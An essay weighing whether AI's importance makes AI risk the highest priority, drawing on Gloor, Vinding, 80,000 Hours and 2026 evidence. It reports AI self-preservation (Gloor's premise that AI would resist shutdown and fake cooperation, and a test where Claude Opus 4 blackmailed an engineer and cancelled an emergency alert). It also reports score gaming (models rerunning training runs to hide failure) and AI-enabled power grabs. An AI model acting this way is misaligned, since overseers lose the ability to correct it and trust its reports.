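# Does the importance of AI make AI risk the highest priority?

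## What it means for AI risk to be the highest priority

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, through loss of human control, misuse or a harmful concentration of power. It is central to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them reason roughly that AI will shape the future more than anything else, so reducing AI risk should come first. Critics often accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows.

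In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding objects to a "rather quick step" from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the view that the best way to prevent bad outcomes is technical safety research aimed at a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff is a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability. Vinding argues that the premise fits many other plans equally well, such as saving money for a time when people know more, or improving the institutions and values that will surround AI. Vinding does not claim that most people in the field make this step, or that its conclusion is unreasonable. Vinding (2018) goes further in an earlier essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, which replies to Lukas Gloor's case for putting AI first. The essay grants that AI poses many serious risks but denies that altruists can expect to do the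 most good by focusing on it.

### Three claims

Part of the trouble is that people use "AI is what matters most" for three different claims:

- AI's future matters enormously, because AI will change how everyone lives and perhaps who or what holds power.
- AI risk is a very large problem, because a catastrophe is likely enough, and would be bad enough, to rank among the worst threats there are.
- The next dollar or hour does more good if it goes to AI safety work (research, policy work and field-building meant to lower AI risk) than if it goes anywhere else.

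Someone deciding what to do needs to know whether the next dollar is best spent on AI risk, and neither of the other two claims establishes that alone. A technological optimist can believe that AI will transform medicine and the economy but will go well without special effort. A pessimist can believe that AI risk is terrible but that nobody has a useful way to spend money on it.

Working on a large problem can still be a poor use of money. Ageing is an example from *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of research institutes work on preventing its causes. But many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve, and 80,000 Hours counts that as a major reason against working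 on it now.

Careful advocates do argue for the step from big problem to priority. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) sets out 80,000 Hours' current case in five premises: AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields; that could trigger a radical transformation of society; the transformation could be extremely fast; it would bring major challenges, including threats to humanity's existence; and work on these challenges is "tractable but neglected". The step to priority depends on the last premise. Qureshi supports the claim of neglect with counts of the people working on these challenges. The main support for tractability is that humans choose to design and deploy AI systems, and so have some influence over how things go. That is a fair reason to think the influence is more than zero, but ranking AI risk against other causes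 also requires some idea of how large it is.

### Where the view came from

The view grew out of philosophical work on the value of the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) credits two forerunners. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, implies that people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) argued from somewhat broader assumptions that what matters most is how humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. According to Crary's *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017. It now means the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority,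 and strong longtermism makes it the dominant one. By 2017, 80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as its top problem for a year. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said it would put its proactive effort into AGI, meaning AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, because AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, laws and norms were not yet set, and it was well placed to help people act in time. It said that it was "taking a bet".

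Beckstead's argument was narrower than the use people have since made of it. One of its steps is that some actions would shape humanity's path in "not-ridiculously-small ways", but it doesn't specify which ones. Beckstead added that the thesis covers only good and bad consequences for the world, not other moral considerations, and that it might not help if everyone were always thinking about the far future. The argument was also conditional on assumptions about value and risk. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead held that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential) becomes the "top global priority" for people who add up value across everyone who might live and who treat risks neutrally. For people who relax those assumptions significantly, health in developing countries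 becomes more pressing.

Even a blunt case for working on AI depends on how AI compares with other risks. *Longtermists should work on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges longtermists to consider careers in or around AI, and its author is more than 75% confident of the claim. The author's main doubt is how bad biological risks could be compared with AI, which arguments about AI alone can't settle.

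### The next dollar

Comparisons of this kind usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a project that is certain to save 100. Most advocates add some caution, and 80,000 Hours, for example, recommends tempering these calculations with common sense and other rules of thumb.

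The expected value that matters to a giver is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar or hour. This is often lower than the average because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours thinks it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

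Extra money can do more good on a smaller problem. For example, if problem A is ten times larger than problem B but already receives a hundred times as much money, and 1% more spending on either would solve a further 0.1% of it, then each extra dollar would do ten times as much good on B.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life gained by solving all of it | 10 million | 1 million |
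| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of 1% more spending | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Healthy years gained from that 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one healthy year | $1,000 | $100 |

If problem A is ten times as large as problem B but receives a hundred times the spending, the next dollar does ten times as much good on B, assuming that an extra 1% of spending solves the same share of either problem. With equal budgets, the next dollar would do ten times as much good on A. A would then fall behind only if an extra 1% of spending solved less than a tenth as large a share of A as of B.

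The standard way to organise this arithmetic is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. In that form each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
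- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves the good done per extra dollar. For problem B, solving 1% of the problem gains 10,000 healthy years, a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, and an extra dollar increases resources by 0.00001%. The product is 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year, as in the table. The same calculation works for an extra hour of work instead of an extra dollar.

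AI risk appears to score well on neglectedness, though the number of people working on it is uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but guesses that the true number is a few thousand, because the analysis covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Both numbers are small, given that The Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. But one more person would enlarge a field of 1,100 by 0.09% and a field of 3,000 by only 0.03%. If the framework's other two ratios stay the same, using the larger number lowers the estimated good that person would do by nearly two thirds.

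Judgments of a problem's importance are uncertain and depend partly on values. To compare unlike problems, 80,000 Hours uses a table of equivalents in which a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction counts the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain, and it judges scale from a longtermist perspective. Someone who gives less weight to future generations could accept every fact in the table and still rank the problems differently.

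The framework can also mislead when its user changes the boundaries of a problem halfway through. In *ITN 201*, Lizka describes how people can trick themselves this way. Someone starts with the problem of vaccinating 100 people, then widens it to include another 100,000 who live in an active war zone and are extremely hard to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, while neglectedness barely changes because hardly anyone works on the new group. Users of the framework often assume that tractability differs between problems by a factor of 100 at most, so they mark it down by no more than that. The wider problem then scores at least ten times better, even though the money would still go to the original 100 people.

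The quick step from AI's importance to AI's priority can have this form. If we count the whole future that AI might shape as the problem, its importance becomes immense, but the next dollar still pays for the same few research projects. Lizka gives a similar case. A person might define success in "preparing for the intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones) so that it includes an ideal division of resources in outer space, and forget to ask whether anyone has a plan for that part. To avoid this, we can count as the problem only what the proposed work can reach, or drop the three factors and estimate a particular project's effect directly. Dropping the factors loses nothing, because they only stand in for what *Evaluation frameworks* says people want to know, which is the "true marginal impact" of their efforts.

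### Who is choosing

Calling AI risk the highest priority has different implications depending on who is choosing. The simplest case is a single donor, whose own talents hardly matter. A gift of $5,000 is too small to use up the best opportunities in any field, so a donor who wants to maximise expected value has reason to give all of it to the best one available. But the donor has to fund a particular organisation with a particular gap in its budget, and a poor project on the most pressing problem can be worse than a good one elsewhere.

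The best choice of career depends heavily on a person's talents. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and its scoring gives an exceptional fit with a problem ten times the weight of a reasonable one. So a person who would be exceptional at pandemic preparedness and reasonable at AI safety does more good working on pandemics, unless, before accounting for fit, an additional worker does more than ten times as much good on AI risk. 80,000 Hours is also reasonably confident that two problems differ only when their scores are about a hundredfold apart. Partly for this reason, it does not tell everyone to work on AI, even though it has shifted its own focus there. It advises readers that an AI role that really suits them is very likely their best option, but accepts that choosing another cause is reasonable.

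A large foundation, unlike a small donor, has to consider how its own spending changes what the next dollar does. Suppose a foundation has $500 million for the two invented problems, and each 1% increase in spending on a problem always solves another 0.1% of it. Problem B starts with a tenfold advantage, but loses it once its budget has grown from $10 million to $100 million. After that, the best plan keeps A's budget at ten times B's. The foundation gives about $127 million to B and about $373 million to A, so B receives about a quarter of the money even though it was the highest priority for the first dollar. A foundation can therefore use a claim about the next dollar to decide where to begin, but not to decide what share of its budget each cause should get. 80,000 Hours similarly recommends that any large group of people who coordinate their careers find the ideal spread of people over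 problems and move towards it.

Governments rarely have to name a single top problem. They fund many things at once, they answer to people who are alive now, and their strongest tool against AI risk may be a law that costs the treasury little. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that standard cost-benefit reasoning might justify concern about the largest risks from AI, without any need for longtermism. More than 1,000 AI scientists and industry leaders made a similarly modest claim when they signed a statement that treats preventing human extinction by AI as "a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war". A minister can agree with that statement without asking whether AI comes first. A government could even be right to spend far more on AI risk in the same year that a private donor's next dollar would do more good buying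 malaria nets.

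## Why AI's future is held to be of fundamental importance

*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is one of the fullest arguments that altruists should attend to AI first because its future matters so much. Lukas Gloor wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that puts particular weight on preventing suffering, and last updated it in 2019.

Gloor uses "intelligence" for the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the most intelligent agents are, almost by definition, the most likely to shape the future. Someone with a high IQ but no self-control may not count as very intelligent in this sense. "AI" here means any future in which some outgrowth of information technology has replaced the biological human mind as the dominant force. This outgrowth could be a single machine, several interacting systems, or human brains copied into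 software.

### Gloor's six premises

1. Human-level AI is plausible this century. A survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of it. Gloor puts the chance that machines surpass human intelligence this century above 15%, even on highly conservative assumptions. If ordinary AI research stalled, engineers might still copy a working brain into a computer, so a sceptic has to doubt both routes.

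2. Humans are not at peak intelligence. Evolution favoured whatever spread genes, and it worked under constraints such as the size of a baby's head at birth. Engineers have more freedom. Signals in computer hardware travel millions of times faster than signals in brains, a computer can fill a warehouse, and anyone can copy a program that works. Gloor compares this with speed, where rockets reach over 36,000 miles an hour and the fastest falcon about 240.

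3. The transition from human-level to superhuman AI could be rapid. An AI that can do AI research could improve itself, and the improved version could do so again. Gloor thinks this might take AI from below human level to far above it in less than a year, but calls the idea speculative and considers a slower change just as worth preparing for. Even ten or twenty years would give governments little time.

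4. AI would be indifferent to human welfare by default. Greater intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goals without changing what they are. Gloor imagines a superintelligent spam filter that fully understands why people object to being killed. It kills them anyway, because dead people send no spam.

5. AI would preserve itself and its goals. The spam filter blocks nothing once somebody switches it off or gives it a different task. Almost any goal therefore gives a system a reason to resist shutdown and reprogramming, and to fake cooperation for as long as humans could enforce either.

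6. AI could spread through space. More matter and energy help with nearly any goal, and a system that maximises never regards its task as finished. Gloor pictures one using the computing power of a whole galaxy to raise its certainty of success from 99.99% to 99.991%.

### The lever and the stakes

These premises describe an enormous event but do not show that anyone can improve its outcome. To argue that AI should be a priority, Gloor adds two claims in the essay's "impact analysis". The first is that shaping AI is the most stable way to influence the future, and the second is that the stakes are highest in the futures that AI dominates.

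The lever claim addresses the worry that we can't help the distant future because nobody can predict it. Gloor proposes influencing something that will still exist later and can respond to whatever happens. The US Constitution, for example, still matters after more than two centuries. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent the next world war, but their work contributed to the United Nations. An AI that protects its own goals would be a similar lever, but it might stay in control for millions or even billions of years.

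Without such a system, Gloor expects the good that people do in the coming decades to "dilute" as societies and their institutions change or collapse. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a campaign wins a good law, and in each later century a tenth of the remaining benefit disappears. However long humanity survives, the total benefit comes to only ten times that of the first century:

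1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 10

Suppose someone puts an equally good rule into the goals of an AI that keeps them for a million years. The rule brings the same benefit in each of 10,000 centuries, for a total a thousand times as large as the law's. If there is only a 10% chance that such an AI ever exists, the expected benefit is still a hundred times as large as the law's. Gloor can therefore recommend concentrating on AI futures without first showing that they are likely.

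But the comparison assumes that both efforts are equally likely to succeed. If the campaign for the law has a one in ten chance and the attempt to influence the AI has a one in ten thousand chance, the campaign is ten times better. Gloor doesn't estimate the chance of influencing an AI's goals. The essay mentions the physicist Leó Szilárd, who lobbied for precautions around nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one. His example is some evidence that early preparation can be worth trying, but it doesn't show which of the two calculations is closer to the truth.

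Some work unrelated to AI also has effects that don't dilute over time. If a pandemic killed everyone, the loss would not fade, so preventing it could have effects as lasting as a change to an AI's goals, at least if humanity would otherwise have survived. The lever claim is most convincing when AI work is compared with an ordinary reform or a charity that helps people for a few decades.

The claim about stakes rests mainly on the sixth premise. Gloor expects superintelligent AI to settle space faster and more efficiently than humans might without it, and so to turn far more matter and energy into complex computation. Depending on the AI's goals, the result could be a vast utopia or suffering on an astronomical scale. Gloor regards the good that altruists can do in a future without superintelligent AI as "capped" by comparison. The two claims reinforce each other because a change has greater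 expected value, good or bad, if it both lasts longer and affects more of the universe.

### One argument for two moralities

People who most want a flourishing future can use this argument by pointing to the utopia. People with a suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, can also use it. Gloor describes several ways an AI that spreads through space could multiply misery. It might use sentient workers without caring about their welfare, or simulate the evolution of life many times over, including the pain of wild animals. It might also come into conflict with another civilisation that has spread through space.

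Most of these scenarios require artificial minds that can suffer. Gloor argues that many views in the philosophy of mind allow for such minds, and that unless we are very confident they are impossible, we should expect most future suffering to occur in futures where superintelligent AI colonises space. A few rare scenarios may account for most of that expected suffering, just as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. So even an unlikely AI outcome can deserve a lot of attention from an altruist focused on reducing suffering.

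The two groups would not always support the same projects, however. Suppose an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing. Someone who wants a flourishing future would regard this as close to the worst possible outcome. Gloor considers it much better than other plausible failures because it contains no suffering. On this view, an AI with half-right values could be worse, for example if it created enormous numbers of minds to make them happy and misjudged how some of them felt. So altruists could disagree about whether research that makes AI somewhat more humane, without getting its values fully right, is excellent or dangerous.

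Gloor also leaves open whether direct work on AI is the best response. Gloor concludes that altruists should choose projects by how they would affect futures ruled by superintelligent AI, but this doesn't mean that everyone should work on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, or even think about AI scenarios. Gloor says the choice between targeted and broad strategies needs further study. The essay's tentative proposals include raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics and of the interests of "weird" minds, though Gloor warns that human values may have no effect on an AI if researchers never learn how to load values into it. Gloor's position is much closer to the broader plans Vinding has in mind than the essay's title suggests.

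### The case 80,000 Hours makes now

80,000 Hours came to focus on AI by asking what the next transition as large as the Industrial Revolution might be. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls that it settled on AI in 2016, when a neural network mastered Go much sooner than expected. Its present case is also more about economic transformation than about one superhuman machine. 80,000 Hours thinks AI that matches people at the work behind innovation and production would probably be enough to cause such a transformation, because companies could run so many copies of it. Estimates range from thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. Some researchers argue that this could compress a century of progress into a decade.

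Of the dangers that worry 80,000 Hours, the closest to the one Gloor describes is loss of control, in which AI systems with their own goals disempower humanity. 80,000 Hours also worries about AI that does exactly what someone wants.

One example is a power grab. Anyone attempting something very large today needs many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a workforce of AI systems could remove that check. A head of state might command military AI trained to obey one person rather than the law. A company might build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Those who gained power this way could use AI to keep it, so the harm might last a very long time.

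80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* is mostly about weapons, especially biological ones. An AI that was good only at biology could still help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Several frontier models have already outperformed human virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. 80,000 Hours thinks cyberattacks alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but they could give an attacker access to biological or nuclear weapons.

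These dangers depend on different parts of Gloor's argument:

| Gloor's premise | Loss of control | Power grab | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI this century | Broadly yes | Broadly yes | No, a narrow tool could be enough |
| AI far above human level | Makes it more likely | Only for some routes | No |
| Rapid transition | Makes it worse | Makes it worse | Makes it worse |
| Indifference by default | Yes, or some other flaw in its goals | No | No |
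| Self-preservation and fixed goals | Largely | No | No |
| Expansion through space | No | No | No |

So the case no longer needs indifference, self-preservation or expansion through space, and it can also be made without a rapid transition. 80,000 Hours accepts that an intelligence explosion might not happen, shortages of computing power or data might slow progress, and some human tasks might be hard to automate. It would then expect lower risks and more time to adapt, but it thinks even a 10% chance of very fast change is worth preparing for.

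The weaker premises are easier to believe, but they also weaken the case for ranking AI first. In Gloor's argument, AI is unique because nothing else would hold so much of the universe to fixed goals for so long. If the concern is misuse, AI is one cause among others of the same catastrophes. Better protective equipment, for instance, might help more against an engineered pandemic than research on AI. 80,000 Hours replies that AI would shape most other problems too, including the military power of the leading countries and how they handle conflict. That is a good reason to consider AI when working on other problems, but it does not obviously justify working on AI instead.

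In 80,000 Hours' advice, a problem's importance and its priority can differ widely. The organisation counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the AI-driven risk. Yet it thinks most people should, for now, keep the risk in mind and not work on it directly, because the field is so young and badly executed plans could backfire. Its current list of problems places loss of control and power concentration in the core group, and lists misuse, the governance of space and the risk of vast future suffering as "emerging priorities".

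### Institutions and the pace of change

Gloor and 80,000 Hours both treat the growth of AI's abilities as the main driver of its effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want people to treat this delay as the start of the analysis and ask how to speed up drug testing.

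Kapoor and colleagues use a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking these bottlenecks seriously. They place many AI company leaders high on the first axis and low on the second. They place some of the industry's strongest critics in the same quadrant, because these critics rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep society safe. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more work in the missing quadrant, which takes both AI and institutions seriously.

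Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had taken a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They called even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies and objected to treating AI like a separate species.

If they are right, Gloor's lever claim is somewhat weaker. Greater intelligence would give less direct control of the future, since an AI would still have to act through companies, courts and governments. Those institutions would also be levers, as Gloor's example of the US Constitution suggests, and reforming them might do as much good as influencing an AI's goals. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider societal resilience, roughly the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences today.

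Institutions may slow the benefits of AI more than the harms, though. A hospital has to wait for a regulator to approve a new drug, but someone making a pathogen doesn't need approval. The need for human cooperation also protects society less if AI systems can replace the people a power grab would depend on. Kapoor and colleagues want defences beyond aligning models and restricting access to them, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Their position is a stronger objection to Gloor's picture of a sudden, complete takeover than to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

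### What the evidence has strengthened

Events up to December 2026 have mostly strengthened the premises that make AI urgent, but have lent much less support to those behind the lever and stakes claims.

A forecast of human-level AI this century now looks very cautious. Todd reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus had cut their median estimate of the time until AGI from 50 years in 2020 to five. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The premise that machines can exceed human abilities was always plausible, and since early 2025 many models have outperformed human experts on a benchmark of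 PhD-level science questions.

There is now also evidence for the first stage of a rapid transition, in which AI speeds up AI research, as Gloor thought it might. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

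A company that works at a steady double speed makes two years of progress in one, but an intelligence explosion requires the speed itself to keep rising. That depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. 80,000 Hours points to computer chips, where doubling the density of components takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Better models may change that result, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly. A rapid transition is much better supported than it was in 2016, but an intelligence explosion is still a forecast.

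The evidence on whether AI systems would be indifferent to people is mixed. Developers adjust a modern system's parameters until it behaves as they want, rather than writing a goal into it as Gloor's spam filter suggests. Todd points out that this rewards behaviour that looks good, not the motives behind it. A system could therefore end up with goals that nobody chose, but those goals need not be indifferent to people. They might include a distorted version of human values, the half-right case that suffering-focused altruists have particular reason to fear.

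Experiments provide some evidence of self-preservation in AI systems. Todd describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read emails saying that a new model would soon replace it, and others implying that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It used the affair for blackmail in 90% of cases. In a more extreme test, it cancelled an emergency alert and left an engineer to die in 65% of cases. Todd adds that people still dispute whether self-preservation explains the behaviour. Even if it does, trying to avoid replacement in a staged test is very different from keeping the same goals for a million years, which Gloor's lever claim requires. The tests provide almost no evidence for that.

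AI's expansion through space remains conjecture. Gloor is right that it fits the known laws of nature, but the prediction also requires future systems to maximise without limit. Gloor acknowledges that engineers could design an AI to have less impact, in which case it might never leave Earth.

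## Assumptions that critics say carry the argument

Vinding argues that even if AI will shape the future more than anything else, the conclusion that AI risk comes first needs extra premises, which people often leave unstated or give too little reason to believe. Vinding made this argument in 2018, in a reply that quotes Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph, and again in 2022, in the shorter essay about the step from AI's dominance to prioritizing technical safety research.

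If an extra premise is false, every argument that relies on it fails. If it is only unsupported, it may still be true, and it is sensible to hold the conclusion less firmly. Some arguments don't need the premise at all. For example, proof that AI will stay on Earth would badly damage Gloor's claim about cosmic stakes, but it would not affect concerns about engineered pandemics.

Vinding seldom claims to have shown that a premise is false, and usually objects that Gloor treats as the default something Vinding finds improbable. The 2022 essay is milder still, since Vinding doubts that it contradicts anyone's stated views and aims it at habits of thought. Vinding argues that people in the field tell one kind of story about AI so often that it comes to mind first, and that terms such as "AI takeoff" make other futures harder to consider.

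Six assumptions matter most in the two essays:

- "AI" keeps one meaning throughout the argument.
- Change will be fast.
- Power will gather in one system.
- That system's goals will stay fixed for ages.
- More is at stake than if humans led the expansion into space.
- Direct work on AI is the best way to influence the outcome.

### "AI" keeps one meaning

Vinding objects that Gloor's essay defines intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals but sometimes uses the word for something narrower, roughly the cognitive ability that IQ tests measure. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he argues, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Smarter people would improve these things over time, but many machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can't double more than a couple of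 times.

The argument relies on two senses of "intelligence", each of which makes a different half of it plausible. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the most intelligent agents will shape the future almost by definition. Computers will surpass people in intelligence if the word means skill at cognitive tasks, and at many tasks they already have. But it takes a further argument to show that a system with superior cognitive ability will also be the best at achieving its goals in a world that people have built for themselves, with their own tools and laws.

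The word "AI" is also ambiguous. Vinding replies that Gloor defines it so broadly that trying to influence an AI future is hardly different from trying to influence the long-term future in general, while most of Gloor's essay is about the much narrower case of a powerful machine with a goal it protects. In the later essay, Vinding points out that "a future dominated by AI" could mean rule by machine-learning software, by copies of human brains, or by people who gradually upgrade their own brains until most of their intelligence is artificial. "Dominated" can also refer to different degrees of control. An elected government is mostly in power, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power.

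Forecasts can change meaning in the same way. Gloor's median date of 2050 comes from a survey about when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Vinding notes that almost everyone farmed two centuries ago, and that people move into new jobs as machines take over old ones. The 2050 date is a forecast for machines that can do most of today's jobs, not for a machine with virtually every human mental ability.

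An advocate can answer most of this by choosing one meaning and keeping to it, as Lifland and colleagues do in their forecasts. Their "superhuman AI researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. That definition doesn't cover power stations, and people can check whether it has been met.

Vinding also questions how much room there is above human ability, using chess as the example. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, a beginner has about 800 points and the best human ever reached 2882. Estimates for perfect play are around 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner, and Vinding suspects that the same holds for skills humans evolved to have, such as dealing with other people. But a player at the ceiling can still be hard to resist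 when the remaining gap is relatively small. By the standard Elo formula, a gap of about 700 points means that the best human would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a perfect player.

AI risk can still be the highest priority once the ambiguity is removed, but the argument must then use either the broad or the narrow meaning. The broad meaning makes the argument easy to accept but gives almost no guidance about which work to do. An argument that uses the narrow meaning can support particular work, but it depends much more heavily on the other five assumptions.

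### Change will be fast

Gloor's case for a rapid transition was that AI could keep improving itself. Vinding replies that people already use their best machines to build better ones, and that decades of exponential growth in computing have come with steady, slightly declining economic growth. Vinding guesses that even with superhuman digital researchers, the hardware behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program, would have been developed nowhere near twice as fast, because someone would still have had to mine the materials, transport them and assemble the machines.

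AI research at Anthropic, however, now seems to go about twice as fast as it used to, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup.

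Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's abilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it and on the quality of the algorithms. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power grows as before, the algorithms have to contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, in the simple model Cotra uses, output grows with the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Tripling the output then takes nine times the labour:

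√9 = 3

Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Cotra then raises the guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

This calculation accounts for the kind of limit that Vinding describes, because scarce computing power is one of the reasons that ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. Even with such a bottleneck, progress can accelerate greatly.

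Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Most of their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their fuller model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027.

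An experiment at the research group Epoch AI provides contrary evidence. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two frontier models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and after correcting for that, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

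Both models also hid the failure by repeating near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had apparently memorised the human paper did better but still fell short, so both having an idea and carrying it out seem to be difficult. Separately, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

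These results are compatible with METR's, because a tool can make researchers many times faster at coding and running experiments without being able to do a whole project alone. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The Epoch experiment does challenge the idea that AI could already take over the research.

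There are also reasons to be careful with METR's number. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

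The forecasters' own record is another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario for 2025 to 2027. They later revised the estimate to about 75%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

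Vinding expected AI's help with AI research to bring only more of the same gradual progress. That now looks wrong, at least for software. The part of the objection about mines, factories and power stations is still open, because METR measured what models can do, not how fast the rest of the economy changes.

AI could be a priority even if change were slow. Vinding argues that slow growth could also end in lock-in, where values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, and that altruists may have a better chance of success in a slower world, with less accidental harm. This argument counts against concentrating on fast takeoff, but not against concentrating on AI. Speed mainly affects what to do first. If AI will transform research within two years, money that a foundation saves for 2040 may arrive too late, but if change is slow, people in 2040 will probably know much better how to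 spend it.

### Power will gather in one system

Gloor assumes that an AI could outwit everyone who might stop it. Vinding questions why a single system would be so much more capable than all the others. He argues that any team that builds a very powerful AI will have competitors with AI that is nearly as good, and that the rest of the world can build specialised systems to contain a rogue one. On this view, a lone machine that overpowers civilisation would be like a Bugatti in the Stone Age, compatible with the laws of physics but not with how technology develops.

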